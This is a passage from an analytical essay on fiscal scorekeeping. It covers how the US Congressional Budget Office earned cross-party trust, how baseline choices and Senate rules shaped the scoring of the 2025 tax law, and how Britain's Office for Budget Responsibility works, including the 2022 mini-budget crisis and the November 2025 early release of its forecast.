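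The parties also fought over how to account for the premiums. The administration argued that they were private payments, because when a rule forces a company to spend money, that spending does not usually count as part of the government's budget. Both Clintons pressed CBO to leave most of the money out of the budget. CBO decided that the premiums were government receipts, since the government would compel people to pay into a programme it had created. No later evidence could have settled the dispute, because the answer was a judgement about what counts as government.

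Republicans were delighted. In *CBO Health Care Report*, Dole (1994) congratulated Reischauer on an "objective and comprehensive analysis" and pointed out that Clinton himself had made CBO his official scorekeeper. Domenici said the report confirmed the need for large new taxes. Clinton called it a minor problem. Robert Matsui, a Democrat on the House tax-writing committee, called the report good news because CBO expected the plan to lower national health spending by 7% by 2004. His chairman, Dan Rostenkowski, acknowledged the political damage.

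Congress never passed the plan. According to Cahill, Joyce thinks that Clinton did more to doom it than CBO did, by insisting on a complete bill of his own instead of drafting one with Congress.

Republicans had praised Reischauer, but they replaced him after winning both chambers in November 1994. Newt Gingrich, their leader in the House, approached James Miller, who had run Reagan's budget office, about becoming director. Dole and Domenici wanted a more traditional choice who would reassure the financial markets, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported. The party settled on O'Neill, a conservative labour economist, and Democrats immediately questioned whether she would be impartial, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995). They had reason to, since her research had supplied arguments against Clinton's health plan.

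### Why unwelcome findings build trust

At the 2015 Brookings event, Bill Gradison, a Republican who entered the House in 1975, recalled that CBO had once published a finding that made Jim Wright, the Democratic Speaker, publicly furious. Del Latta, the senior Republican on the House Budget Committee, then told Gradison that "maybe this place is on the level". Gradison could not remember what the finding was. This is one conversation recalled decades later, but it shows a member of the minority coming to trust CBO because it had angered the majority.

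Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, models a related case in which a decision maker must act on imperfect advice and may gain more from a biased adviser than from a neutral one. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, explains that this is because an adviser who recommends against his own bias warns of a danger more clearly than a neutral adviser could. For example, a neutral adviser might reject 80% of bad plans and 20% of good ones, so his rejection is four times as likely for a bad plan as for a good one. An enthusiast for such plans might reject only 20% of the bad ones and 1% of the good ones. He misses most of the bad plans, but his rejection is twenty times as likely for a bad plan as for a good one.

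Calvert's decision maker knows the adviser's bias and wants to learn about the policy. Members of Congress in 1977 were not sure whether CBO was biased, and they could learn about that from its findings. A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how much. Start with even odds that the office is impartial. Suppose an impartial office contradicts its own side on 60% of the occasions when it could, and a partisan one on 15%. After one such finding, the probability that the office is impartial is:

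(0.5 × 0.60) ÷ (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 80%

After two independent findings of this kind, it is:

(0.5 × 0.60²) ÷ (0.5 × 0.60² + 0.5 × 0.15²) = 94%

Each finding against the office's own side multiplies the odds that it is impartial by four. A member who began 10% confident that CBO was impartial would be 31% confident after one such finding and 64% after two. If a member is 80% confident after the first finding and the second favours the office's own side, confidence falls to about 65%, because a partisan office produces favourable findings more often than an impartial one.

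By this reasoning, Rivlin's attacks on Ford's and Reagan's figures were weak evidence of impartiality, since a loyal Democrat might have made them too. Her analysis of Carter's plan, Penner's doubts about Reagan's budget, and Reischauer's estimate for Clinton were stronger evidence.

### Weaknesses in the argument

The 94% figure depends on the two findings being independent, and they may not be. A partisan office could contradict its own side now and then to build a reputation, and save its bias for the votes that matter most. Suppose a partisan office that has contradicted its side once will do so again half the time, while an impartial office still does so 60% of the time. The second finding then raises the probability that the office is impartial only from 80% to 83%.

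For this reason, how much a finding hurts the office's own side matters more than the number of findings. A partisan Democratic office could have called Carter's figures slightly optimistic without doing the party much harm. But Reischauer's report damaged a Democratic president's central domestic proposal, which is far more harm than a partisan Democrat would likely have accepted to build a reputation.

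Carter, Reagan and Clinton all proposed large changes, and each time CBO thought the president too optimistic. These disputes are decent evidence that CBO was not loyal to a party, but they do not rule out too much caution, because an office that was too sceptical of every new proposal would have left much the same record. Joyce acknowledges that budget offices almost always demand more proof than a policy's supporters would like, but he thinks this bias is justified because many people are looking for a free lunch. David Wessel of Brookings gave the critics' reply that if CBO credits only savings that are nearly certain, Congress has less reason to try changes in health care that might save money.

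Unwelcome findings are also weak evidence of competence, because an office that picked its figures at random would often contradict both parties and get angry calls from both. Members of Congress needed other reasons to think CBO's analysts were good at their work, such as how the office recruited them and the explanations it published.

The choice of cases is another weakness, because people remember the estimates that enraged a president better than the many that pleased one, and the toy calculation needs both kinds. Much of the history also comes from former directors and from Joyce, who worked at CBO from 1991 to 1996. Cahill complains that Joyce's book leaves out how members of Congress saw the office.

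### Congress's need for its own numbers

Another explanation is that Congress supported CBO mainly because it needed its own figures to challenge the president's. In Waxman's *This Is Why the Congressional Budget Office Was Created* (2017), Joyce says that executive agencies estimated the cost of bills before 1974, and that their estimates tended to depend on whether the president liked the bill. Under Richard Nixon, many members stopped trusting those estimates. Spending on new programmes such as Medicare also continued each year without a fresh vote, which made long-run estimates more important.

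Rivlin favoured this explanation. In her anniversary speech she agreed that leadership, good staff and non-partisan work had helped, but said they could not have guaranteed CBO's survival. She compared it with the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science. That office had an able director, skilled staff, widely read reports and support from both parties, and Congress still closed it in 1995. Rivlin thought Congress could manage without its own science advice but needed its own budget figures to exercise its constitutional power over spending.

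Domenici's need for independent figures explains his defence of Rivlin better than the theory that unwelcome findings build trust. Rivlin leaned Democratic, so her criticism of a Republican president had given Republicans little proof that she was impartial. But Domenici chaired a committee that would have had to depend on the White House's figures if the White House could choose who checked them.

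Congress's need for its own figures probably explains why CBO survived, but it does not explain why both parties would use the same figures. Each party could have hired its own analysts, and the Budget Committees already had some. The minority also had less to gain from a stronger Congress, since the majority controlled it. Latta needed some sign that CBO would not simply work for the Democrats, and Wright's anger gave him one. The disputes with presidents of both parties help explain why the minority came to accept CBO's estimates. Most of those disputes came before the attacks on CBO that began in 1995, when Republicans controlled both chambers for the first time since the office was founded.

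## The rules that give a score its force

A CBO estimate is only advice. Congress can pass a bill that CBO expects to cost a trillion dollars, and the president can sign it. An estimate can block a bill only if Congress has already set itself a limit and a member objects.

Congress sets many of these limits through its budget resolution, an agreement between the two chambers that is due by 15 April each year. The resolution recommends a total for federal spending, and Congress divides that total among its committees, as the Congressional Research Service explains. If a committee's bill would exceed its share, a member can raise a point of order, an objection that the bill breaks a rule of the chamber. If the Senate's presiding officer upholds the objection to a whole bill, the bill goes back to committee.

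If nobody objects, the bill goes ahead however far it exceeds the limit. In the House, the majority can also block objections in advance by adopting a special rule that waives them, so a score is unlikely to stop a united majority there. The Senate's rules for reconciliation are much harder to set aside.

### Reconciliation and the Byrd rule

Most major bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, but reconciliation bills can pass with a simple majority because the Budget Act limits debate on them to 20 hours. Congress has considered 29 such bills since 1980 and enacted 24, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* (2026). Most aimed to reduce deficits, but those of 2017, 2021 and 2025 increased them.

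Congress can use the procedure only after it adopts a budget resolution that sets dollar targets for named committees. According to the Congressional Research Service's *H.Con.Res. 14*, the resolution behind the 2025 tax and health law set targets for 11 House committees and 10 Senate committees. It allowed the Senate Finance Committee, which writes tax law, to add up to $1.5 trillion to deficits over ten years.

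A bill that needs only a simple majority attracts proposals that have little to do with the budget. In October 1985 Senator Robert Byrd complained that one reconciliation bill contained 122 of them. The Senate adopted a rule against such additions, now known as the Byrd rule. The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) explains it in detail.

A provision breaks the rule if it does not change spending or revenue, if it costs money while its committee is missing its target, or if it raises deficits after the period the bill covers and nothing else in the same title offsets the increase. Estimates largely decide these tests. A provision also breaks the rule if it lies outside the committee's jurisdiction, changes Social Security, or has a budgetary effect that is "merely incidental" to the rest of it. No estimate can settle whether an effect is merely incidental, because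 someone has to judge what the provision is mainly for.

In 1996, for example, CBO's score showed that the Finance Committee's part of a welfare bill fell short of some of the savings the budget resolution required. As a result, senators could raise a point of order against any provision in the committee's title that cost money, even one unrelated to the shortfall. Senators have used this test only twice, probably because committees check their totals before their bills reach the floor. Under a 1993 precedent, a provision may pass the first test if CBO can confirm that it would change spending or revenue, even if CBO cannot say by how much.

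The Senate parliamentarian, a non-partisan official, advises the presiding officer on whether a provision breaks the rule. She gives most of her advice before the debate, when staff from both parties go through the text with her and the drafters remove or rewrite any provisions that would break it. If the presiding officer upholds an objection on the floor, the Senate strikes the provision and keeps the rest of the bill. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes, so the majority party usually needs votes from the minority.

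### Who chooses the estimate

Section 312 of the Congressional Budget Act determines whose figures count for these limits. Its text, reproduced in Budget Counsel's *Congressional Budget Act of 1974*, bases the levels of spending and revenue on "estimates made by the Committee on the Budget" of the House or Senate, and does not mention CBO. The committees normally use figures from CBO and JCT, but they decide which figures to use.

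In practice, the Budget Committee chairs determine the estimates. The House let its chair speak for the committee rather than read section 312 as requiring the whole committee to vote on every estimate, which would have meant a meeting each time a budget question came up. It wrote this practice into its rules in 2011. The Senate chair can also determine the estimates, according to Brookings' *What are budget baselines*. The Senate Budget Committee's *FY 2026 Budget Resolution Section by Section* explains that each chair may also file the committees' spending limits if the two chambers adopt the resolution without a formal conference.

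In 2025 Lindsey Graham, the Republican chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, used this power to change the baseline. In CBO's own baseline, many of Congress's 2017 tax cuts expired at the end of 2025. The budget resolution let Graham adjust for "current tax policy", and he set the Senate's baseline as if 26 provisions of the 2017 law would continue. JCT estimated the cost of continuing them, and CBO and JCT then scored the bill against the adjusted baseline.

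### Two scores for one law

CBO estimated that Public Law 119-21 would add $3,394 billion to deficits from 2025 to 2034, measured against its usual baseline. It rounded the figure to $3.4 trillion in a letter to senior Democrats, *CBO’s Estimates of the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Effects of Public Law 119-21* (2025). CBO also found that the law would reduce deficits by $366 billion if the baseline already included the 2017 tax cuts, according to the Washington Examiner's *CBO says ‘big, beautiful bill’ will add $3.4 trillion to deficits* (2025).

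On 28 June, three days before the Senate passed its version, the Congressional Budget Office (2025) estimated that a draft would also reduce deficits against the Senate's baseline, by $508 billion. The enacted law saved $142 billion less, so the changes made in the last few days were expensive by either party's accounting.

The deficit with the bill is the same in both of the law's scores, so the gap between them comes entirely from the baselines:

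$3,394 billion − (−$366 billion) = $3,760 billion

That is roughly what it costs to continue the 26 provisions. The government borrows the same amount whichever baseline is used, but the bill's score includes this cost only when measured against current law. The Senate's baseline already contains the cost, so a score measured against it leaves the cost out.

The choice made a large difference under the Byrd rule. Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Senate Budget Committee, asked CBO about the Finance Committee's part of the draft, which contained the tax cuts. CBO replied on 29 June in Congressional Budget Office's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance, Within an Amendment* (2025), with the Senate's version of each answer in the footnotes:

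| The Finance Committee's title | Against current law | Against the Senate's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Change in deficits, 2025–2034 | Up by nearly $3.5 trillion | Down by $0.3 trillion |
| Within the $1.5 trillion limit? | No | Yes |
| Higher deficits after 2034? | Yes | No |

The title exceeded the committee's limit and raised deficits after 2034 when measured against current law. Democrats could have objected to the tax cuts on both grounds. Republicans, with 53 seats, could not have waived the rule alone and would have had to shrink the tax cuts or let them expire again. The title passed both tests under the Senate's baseline, so Republicans could make the tax cuts permanent. According to Brookings, people who had worked with the parliamentarian said she had previously been sceptical of using such a baseline for reconciliation. But she advises on the rules, and under section 312 the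 Budget Committee chooses the estimates.

### The case for each baseline

Supporters of the Senate's baseline argue that it reflects what people actually pay. A family whose tax rate stays at 22% next year has not had a tax cut, even if the law would otherwise have raised the rate. The White House Office of Management and Budget took this view in its *2025 Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act Annual Report* (2026), arguing that a better benchmark would include the extension of the 2017 tax cuts. Supporters can also ask why the rule that keeps spending programmes such as food assistance in CBO's baseline after they expire does not cover expiring tax cuts too.

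But Graham's adjustment also treated expiring policies unequally, because it covered only 26 provisions of one law. The larger tax credits for health insurance that Congress first passed in 2021 were also due to expire at the end of 2025, but extending them would still have counted as a cost.

The argument for scoring against current law is that it counts the cost of extending a temporary tax cut. When Congress passes a tax cut with an end date, the score includes its cost only up to that date. If a later extension is scored as costing nothing, the cost of the remaining years never appears in any score. Suppose a tax cut costs $100 billion a year. A majority could pass it for one year, with a score of $100 billion, and then extend it for nine more years with a score of zero. The tax cut would cost $1 trillion over the decade, but the scores would total only $100 billion.

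This makes current law the better baseline for limiting what Congress borrows. The Senate's baseline is still useful for showing how much a bill would change people's taxes from what they pay now, and publishing that figure alongside the official one would do no harm. The fairest way to deal with the inconsistency over spending programmes would be to write one rule for everything that expires, before anyone knows which party it will help.

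### Writing bills to fit the score

Committees usually know whether a bill is within its limits before the official estimate comes out. CBO often gives them preliminary figures in confidence while they are drafting, so that they can revise the text. A committee might submit several versions of a tax credit with different income limits and keep the most generous one that meets its target. This helps members avoid accidental overspending, but it also means that the committee has already adjusted the bill to produce the score that CBO publishes.

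Not everyone sees these early figures. Representative Glenn Grothman complained to CBO that members can be "operating in the dark" when a committee votes on a bill, because the agency doesn't have to produce a full estimate until the committee has approved the bill. CBO answered that members can ask for preliminary information about any public text, but that preparing all of that information for publication would take more time and staff.

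The most common way to lower a score is to make a policy temporary. The 2025 law made the main 2017 tax cuts permanent but gave several other tax breaks an end date. CBO estimated that the law would cost $4.1 trillion over ten years, including interest. Making ten of the temporary provisions permanent would add $858 billion, according to the American Action Forum's *CBO Estimates the Fiscal Impact of the One Big Beautiful Bill*, bringing the total to about $5 trillion. The end dates therefore lowered the score by about a sixth. If a later Congress extends these tax breaks, as this one extended the 2017 cuts, the actual cost will be higher than CBO's estimate, even though CBO scored the text correctly.

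The law adds $602 billion to the deficit in 2027 but only $225 billion in 2032, because its tax cuts shrink and its spending cuts grow. CBO expected it to reduce revenue by $582 billion in 2028 but by only $413 billion in 2031, after some of the tax breaks have ended. The Finance Committee's title, which includes the Medicaid changes, cuts spending by $942 billion over the decade, but only 21% of that comes in the first five years.

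This pattern also helped the bill pass the Byrd rule's test for later years. Measured against the Senate's baseline, the draft of 28 June cost $270 billion in 2026 and saved $224 billion in 2034. A bill that saves that much by 2034 is unlikely to raise deficits afterwards, provided that future Congresses let the tax breaks expire and the spending cuts take effect. The budget rules reward this timing whatever the reason for it. The yearly figures do not prove that anyone chose the dates to improve the score, since there can be practical reasons for delay, such as the time states need to prepare for new Medicaid rules.

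Delaying a new benefit has a similar effect. Suppose a bill creates a benefit that costs $50 billion a year and pays for it with a tax that raises $30 billion a year. If both start at once, the bill adds $200 billion to deficits over ten years. If the tax starts at once and the benefit starts in the fifth year, the ten-year figures balance:

tax: $30 billion × 10 years = $300 billion

benefit: $50 billion × 6 years = $300 billion

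After the tenth year, the bill loses $20 billion a year. The Byrd rule's test for later years should identify this loss in a reconciliation bill, but an ordinary bill does not have to pass that test.

Drafters can also move revenue across the end of the ten-year window. The federal fiscal year ends on 30 September. If a bill requires companies to pay $40 billion of tax in September of the tenth year instead of October, its ten-year score improves by $40 billion, although nobody pays any more tax. Revenue in the eleventh year falls by $40 billion, but the score does not cover that year.

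### Pay-as-you-go and the White House budget office

Another limit applies after a bill becomes law. Under the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010, the tax and direct spending laws that Congress passes in a session must not together add to deficits. If they do, the president's budget office must order automatic spending cuts, known as sequestration.

The budget office keeps two scorecards, one covering five years and the other ten. It adds up the cost of the new laws over each period and spreads it evenly across the years. The cut for the coming year is the larger of the two averages. For the 2025 law, CBO calculated:

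five years: $2.07 trillion ÷ 5 = $415 billion a year

ten years: $3.39 trillion ÷ 10 = $339 billion a year

CBO therefore expected the law to require a cut of $415 billion in 2026. But CBO's figure had no legal effect, because the White House budget office generally uses its own estimates. Congress can require the office to use estimates from CBO and JCT, but has rarely done so. The budget office's five-year scorecard, released in January 2026, showed $529 billion a year, partly because it ran a year longer than CBO's figures and covered all the laws passed that session.

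The government could not have made a cut of either size. The Act limits the reduction in Medicare to 4%, or $45 billion in 2026, and exempts Social Security and many programmes for people on low incomes. According to CBO, that left about $120 billion in other spending that the budget office could cancel. Cancelling all of it and making the full Medicare cut would have saved about $165 billion, or 40% of the required amount.

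It ended up cancelling nothing under the Act. House Budget Committee Democrats' *CBO Confirms the Republicans’ Big Ugly Law Explodes the Deficit* (2025) had listed half a trillion dollars of automatic Medicare cuts among the law's effects, which was accurate under the rules then in force. In November 2025, Congress included a sentence in a government funding law that set both scorecards to zero, as it had done at the end of 2024. Representative Andrew Clyde compared the practice to running up a trillion-dollar credit card bill each year and then shredding the statement. The Senate has also had its own pay-as-you-go rule, and a statute published by GovInfo instructed the Budget Committee chairman to set those balances to zero in 2012.

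The White House budget office's report also shows how little the scorecard constrained what the administration could claim. It lists the 2025 law as saving $1.4 trillion, which it calls the "true budgetary impact", and puts $5.8 trillion of tax relief on a separate line. The two lines net to a cost of $4.4 trillion, which the office had to enter on its scorecard. Congress later erased the entry.

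### A bill to let committees hire their own scorekeepers

In March 2025 Representative Claudia Tenney, a Republican, introduced H.R. 2524, a bill that would weaken CBO's position further. It would let the chair of any House committee except Appropriations get a cost estimate from one of the ten largest accounting firms registered with the regulator of company audits. According to Congress.wiki's summary, the firm's estimate would replace CBO's for enforcing budget rules, including those for reconciliation and pay-as-you-go, and CBO would not have to produce its own. The summary shows no progress on the bill since the day Tenney introduced it.

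The bill might get committees faster estimates, and CBO receives more requests than it can handle. Large accounting firms know a great deal about taxes. But they have corporate clients whose taxes depend on the bills they would score, and a firm that wanted more work from a committee would have a reason to please the chair.

The bill would let a chair get a score that is too low even if every firm were honest. Suppose a proposal will cost $100 billion, and ten firms make independent estimates that are right on average but have a standard deviation of $20 billion. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the lowest of the ten estimates will be about $69 billion on average. A chair who could ask all ten firms for their estimates before hiring one could choose the lowest, which would be nearly a third too low. With CBO as the only scorekeeper, a chair has no other estimates to pick from.

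Budget Committee chairs can already choose which estimates count, so H.R. 2524 would extend an existing power to more people. It would be worse than section 312 because CBO might not produce an estimate at all. When Graham changed the baseline, Merkley could ask CBO what the same text would cost against current law and get an answer the next day. If a committee had hired a private firm to score the bill, CBO might have had no estimate to give.

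### Limits that a majority can lift

Congress cannot bind itself as a loan agreement binds a borrower, because it can always change its own rules. A rule can only determine who has to agree before a limit is lifted. Waiving the Byrd rule takes 60 senators. Erasing the pay-as-you-go scorecard took a new law, which needed some Democratic votes in the Senate. Many Democrats had opposed the tax cuts, but they had little reason to insist on cuts to Medicare as the penalty. Changing the baseline took one chairman with his party's support, which is probably why Republicans dealt with the $1.5 trillion limit that way.

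S. 2090, a 2025 Senate bill that Congress.wiki reproduces, would make the limits harder to waive by raising the threshold for waiving points of order to two-thirds. It would not have affected the 2025 tax cuts, because the cuts did not break the limit when measured against the Senate's baseline, so Republicans never needed a waiver. A reform aimed at the dispute over the baseline would have to set the baseline in law or require more than one party's agreement to change it.

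The limits still had some effect. Because of them, Republicans had to argue about the baseline and give many tax breaks an end date, and they had to do both in public. CBO had no say over which total counted, but it calculated both, and anyone who compared them could see that the change of baseline had removed $3.76 trillion from the bill's official cost.

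## How the Office for Budget Responsibility works and what happened when it was bypassed

CBO's figures count against congressional limits only if the Budget Committees use them. In Britain, the government adopts the OBR's forecast as its own, and the OBR uses it to judge whether the Chancellor is keeping to the government's borrowing rules. According to the House of Commons Treasury Committee's report *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026), only two other national bodies, in Belgium and the Netherlands, produce their government's official forecast.

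### The OBR's powers and their limits

The Treasury sets the borrowing rules in a document called the Charter for Budget Responsibility. The main rule requires revenue to exceed day-to-day spending in 2029–30. Another requires debt, minus financial assets, to be falling as a share of the economy by then. Chancellors can change these rules, and several have, but they cannot change the forecast. The Charter allows them to disagree with it if they explain why to Parliament. They would also have to convince the investors who lend to the government, who might well suspect them of rejecting the forecast because it was inconvenient.

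The Chancellor nominates the three members of the Budget Responsibility Committee, for terms of up to five years, but needs the Treasury Committee's consent to appoint or dismiss them. A chancellor who dislikes a forecast therefore cannot sack the forecasters without the agreement of MPs from several parties. George Osborne, who created the OBR as Chancellor, said he wanted "absolutely no doubt that this is an independent body". The Chancellor still has some influence, because the Treasury decides when to fill a vacancy and how much funding the OBR gets. It has fixed the OBR's budget at £6.4 million a year until 2027–28. If prices rise by 3% a year, that will buy about 6% less in the third year than in the first.

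Because the OBR is banned from examining alternative policies, it has to base its forecast on what ministers say they will do, even if it doubts that they will do it. For years after 2011, chancellors repeatedly cancelled planned rises in fuel duty, while the forecasts kept including revenue from the next rise. The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Fortifying the fiscal framework report published* (2026) describes the resulting flaw in the debt rule, which is that a government can meet the rule with promises it never keeps.

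### From first forecast to Budget day

The October 2026 Budget shows how a forecast round works. On 20 July the OBR gave the incoming Chancellor, John Healey, an assessment of the economy and the public finances. Over the summer it turned this into a "pre-measures" forecast, which leaves out any new measures he might announce in the Budget. OBR economists projected wages, prices, unemployment and interest rates. Government departments used those projections to forecast each tax and type of spending, and OBR staff questioned officials about their methods and the latest data.

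The OBR finished the economic part of the forecast on 8 September, using market prices averaged over the ten working days to 19 August. Those prices were ten weeks old by Budget day. An earlier cut-off gives the Chancellor a stable forecast to plan around, but makes it more likely that energy prices or interest rates will have moved by the time he speaks.

The Treasury tells the OBR which measures the Chancellor is considering. The tax authority or the welfare department drafts a costing for each one, and the OBR challenges it. Suppose a new tax would raise £1 billion if nobody changed their behaviour. Officials might assume people will avoid 20% of it, leaving £800 million. If the OBR thinks they will avoid 35%, its estimate would be £650 million. The two sides exchange evidence and revise the draft, often several times.

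The OBR then certifies the costing if it considers the figure a reasonable central estimate. Otherwise it must say that it disagrees, or that it lacked the time or information to decide. It also publishes the costing's uncertainty rating. The October 2026 forecast has a section on measures with highly uncertain costings and another updating the costings of earlier measures.

Next, the OBR adds the measures to the forecast and considers whether they change the economy. Under criteria it published in November 2025, the OBR explicitly includes a policy's effect on the economy's capacity only if that effect is at least 0.1% of potential output by the forecast's final year. In an economy of about £3 trillion, that is £3 billion. The threshold saves the OBR from arguing over tiny effects, but it could also exclude effects that are large in total. Ten reforms that each raised output by 0.05% would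 together add 0.5%, though none would qualify alone.

A chancellor can also keep a policy out of the forecast by leaving it vague, because the Charter requires the OBR to include only decisions it can quantify with reasonable accuracy. This may already be a problem. OBR officials told MPs on 4 November 2026 that much of the October Budget was not detailed enough to assess accurately (Brusnahan, 2026, *OBR*).

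### Borrowed models and borrowed staff

The OBR relies heavily on government departments' models and the officials who run them, whereas CBO runs its own models. The OBR had only 55 staff in March 2026, according to ABC Money's *Chancellor approves Jayne Almond and Ciaran Martin for OBR oversight board* (2026). To make its reliance on departments workable, the 2011 Act gives the OBR a right to any government information it reasonably needs and lets it demand explanations from the officials who hold that information.

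The arrangement lets the OBR draw on detailed tax and benefit records and on people who have worked with them for years. But the officials who draft the costings work for the ministers who want the policies. OBR staff can ask why a model gives a certain answer, but they may not notice a mistake buried in its code. The OBR reported that in 2025–26 no minister, adviser or official had pressed it to change its analysis or conclusions. That is reassuring about the OBR's own analysis, but it doesn't rule out pressure on officials before they send the OBR a draft.

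### The budget without a forecast

Liz Truss became prime minister on 6 September 2022 and made Kwasi Kwarteng her Chancellor. The OBR sent him a draft forecast that day and offered to update it with his new policies in time to publish it alongside them. Richard Hughes, who then chaired the OBR, later told MPs that his office could have met the Charter's legal requirements by the date Kwarteng chose for the announcement. Kwarteng did not ask for the update and said that a forecast would follow later. The law required two forecasts a year, but not one for every large announcement.

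On 23 September he announced tax cuts that would cost £45 billion a year by 2026–27. He cancelled a planned rise in corporation tax, reversed a rise in national insurance (a tax on earnings), cut the basic rate of income tax and abolished the top rate. The government had also just promised energy subsidies, which the Treasury expected to cost about £60 billion in their first six months. The Treasury published its own costings of the tax cuts, but there was no official forecast of how much the government would have to borrow or whether its debt would start to fall.

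Investors sold gilts, the bonds the British government issues to borrow money. When the price of a gilt falls, its yield, the return a buyer gets by holding it, rises. The yield on ten-year gilts rose from about 3.5% on 22 September to about 4.5% on 27 September. The thirty-year yield rose from about 3.8% before the announcement to about 5% on 28 September. That day the Bank of England offered to buy up to £5 billion of long-dated gilts daily, and the thirty-year yield fell by about a percentage point within hours. The Bank ended the purchases on 14 October, having bought £19 billion of gilts.

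Kwarteng dropped his plan to abolish the top tax rate on 3 October and lost his job on 14 October. His successor, Jeremy Hunt, reversed most of the remaining tax cuts three days later. Truss announced her resignation on 20 October.

### What moved the gilt market

Several things besides the decision to bypass the OBR were pushing yields up at once. Central banks were raising interest rates around the world. On 22 September, the day before Kwarteng spoke, the Bank of England raised its own rate and confirmed plans to sell some of its gilts. Kwarteng then added a large amount to expected borrowing when inflation was close to 10%.

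Pension funds made the fall in prices much worse. Many had used borrowed money to hold more gilts than they could otherwise afford, because gilts rise and fall in value with the pensions that the funds will have to pay. Suppose a fund has £30 million of its own and borrows £60 million to hold £90 million of thirty-year gilts. A rise in yields like the one in September 2022 cuts their price by about a fifth:

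gilts: £90 million − £18 million = £72 million

the fund's own money: £72 million − £60 million = £12 million

The fund's gilts were worth three times its own money at the start and are now worth six times its own money. To get back to three, the fund has to sell £36 million of gilts, half of those it has left, unless the pension scheme behind it can quickly supply cash. When many funds sell at once, prices fall again and the funds have to sell more.

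This forced selling probably accounted for a large part of the peak in yields. When the Bank promised to buy gilts on 28 September, the thirty-year yield lost most of its recent rise, even though the tax cuts were still government policy and there was still no forecast. Forced selling does not explain why yields rose in the first place, and long-dated yields climbed again in October before Hunt's reversal brought them down.

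The effect of the missing forecast is much harder to isolate. *The OBR* (Curtice, Smith and Stone, 2026) cites evidence that independent fiscal institutions help lower government borrowing costs. Sidelining one plausibly raises them, but the evidence covers many countries and years, so it can't be used to measure the effect of one missing forecast in a single week.

A forecast might even have caused a sell-off of its own, since it would have confirmed that borrowing was set to rise sharply. But Kwarteng would have had every reason to publish a good forecast, so investors could infer from his refusal that he expected a bad one. They then had to guess how bad. He might also have made the package smaller if he had known that the OBR would publish its assessment the same day. The Bank's purchases and the policy reversals calmed the market without a forecast. Yields had already fallen back to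 around their levels before Kwarteng's announcement when the OBR finally published one on 17 November. To me, this order of events suggests that the missing forecast aggravated a crisis that the tax cuts and the pension funds could have produced without it, though it doesn't show exactly how much each contributed.

### The trigger in the 2024 Act

Labour won the July 2024 election and passed the Budget Responsibility Act within weeks. The Act requires the Treasury to ask the OBR for a report before a minister announces "fiscally significant" measures, which the Charter defines as those costing at least 1% of national output in any year. If the Treasury does not ask, the OBR must still produce a report as soon as practicable. The Act exempts temporary responses to emergencies, such as a pandemic.

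Kwarteng's tax cuts would have passed the threshold easily. The British economy was heading for a little under £3 trillion in 2026–27:

£45 billion ÷ £2.9 trillion ≈ 1.6%

The Act would still have let him announce them, but the OBR would have published an assessment whether he wanted one or not, which removes most of the benefit of refusing one. The threshold is high, now about £30 billion a year, so a chancellor could announce permanent tax cuts of £25 billion without triggering a report.

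### The early release of November 2025

The OBR normally publishes its forecast when the Budget speech ends. On 26 November 2025, thousands of people read it before Chancellor Rachel Reeves had finished speaking. At about 11:30, a web developer began uploading the documents to what everyone involved believed was a private area of the OBR's website. At 11:41, almost an hour before Reeves began speaking at 12:34, Reuters reported that the Budget's tax rises would bring in £26.1 billion by 2029–30.

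The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, traced the cause to a setting in the software that managed downloads. The setting let visitors open documents in their browser, but it also put each file at a public web address as soon as the developer uploaded it. Anyone could guess that address because it followed the same pattern as in earlier years (BBC, 2025). The NCSC's *Early access to OBR Economic and Fiscal Outlook* (2026) records 534 failed attempts to open the file before it existed. An automated program very probably made 520 of them, trying every 60 to 90 seconds for hours at a time since the previous afternoon. The first full download, at 11:35, went to an IP address that this program had used.

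The file was on the site for up to 38 minutes, from the start of the upload until staff removed it at 12:08. People could download it for about 32 of those minutes. After that, copies remained on a network that stores popular web pages around the world, and a few people could still get the file there until 16:16. OBR staff could not clear these copies themselves because the network belonged to a subcontractor of the OBR's web host.

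Hughes apologised the same day and announced an investigation (Hughes, 2025, *Letter from Richard Hughes to Dame Meg Hillier MP*). The OBR's non-executive members, who oversee its work, led the investigation and reported on 1 December. They found no sign of hacking or a deliberate leak, but they called the episode the worst failure in the OBR's history. They held its leadership over the years ultimately responsible, in a passage that a Treasury minister read to the Commons (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Hughes resigned the day they reported, months after the government had given him a second five-year term.

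The first investigation counted 43 downloads, because the OBR did not have the subcontractor's records. With those records, the NCSC found at least 24,701. It also found 16 successful requests for the March 2025 forecast before the end of that day's speech. No records survive for earlier forecasts, so nobody can say how long outsiders had been able to read them early.

People who read the forecast early could have traded on it. The office, which asks people to trust work they cannot check, had also failed at a task that anyone could judge. None of this made the forecast less accurate or less impartial.

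### A new chair and new publication rules

The two remaining members of the Budget Responsibility Committee, David Miles and Tom Josephs, ran the OBR for the next seven months. The Treasury began looking for a new chair only on 20 February 2026 (Markson, 2026, *HMT launches search for next OBR chair*). In June it nominated Jonathan Haskel, a professor at Imperial College London who studies productivity and helped set interest rates at the Bank of England from 2018 to 2024. The Treasury Committee approved him in July and complained that the nomination had taken more than six months. MPs can veto a nominee but cannot force the Treasury to nominate one quickly, so a government could weaken the OBR by leaving its posts empty.

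The OBR had kept its own website partly to demonstrate its independence. The NCSC concluded that such a small office could not easily keep the site secure and recommended publishing on GOV.UK, the government's main website. In March 2026 the Treasury published the forecast there on the OBR's behalf. The OBR's *Response to the November 2025 Economic and fiscal outlook publication error* (2026) describes interim arrangements that use both sites. The change probably reduces the OBR's independence only slightly, since the Treasury already sees the forecast before publication and gains no power to alter it.

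The government also tightened its own security because newspapers had printed many stories about the Budget before the OBR's mistake. Ross Martin's *Budget leak bigger than thought says NSCS* lists the changes, including a new label for the most sensitive documents, limits on who can open or print them, and a block on sending them as attachments.

### The dispute over the OBR's role

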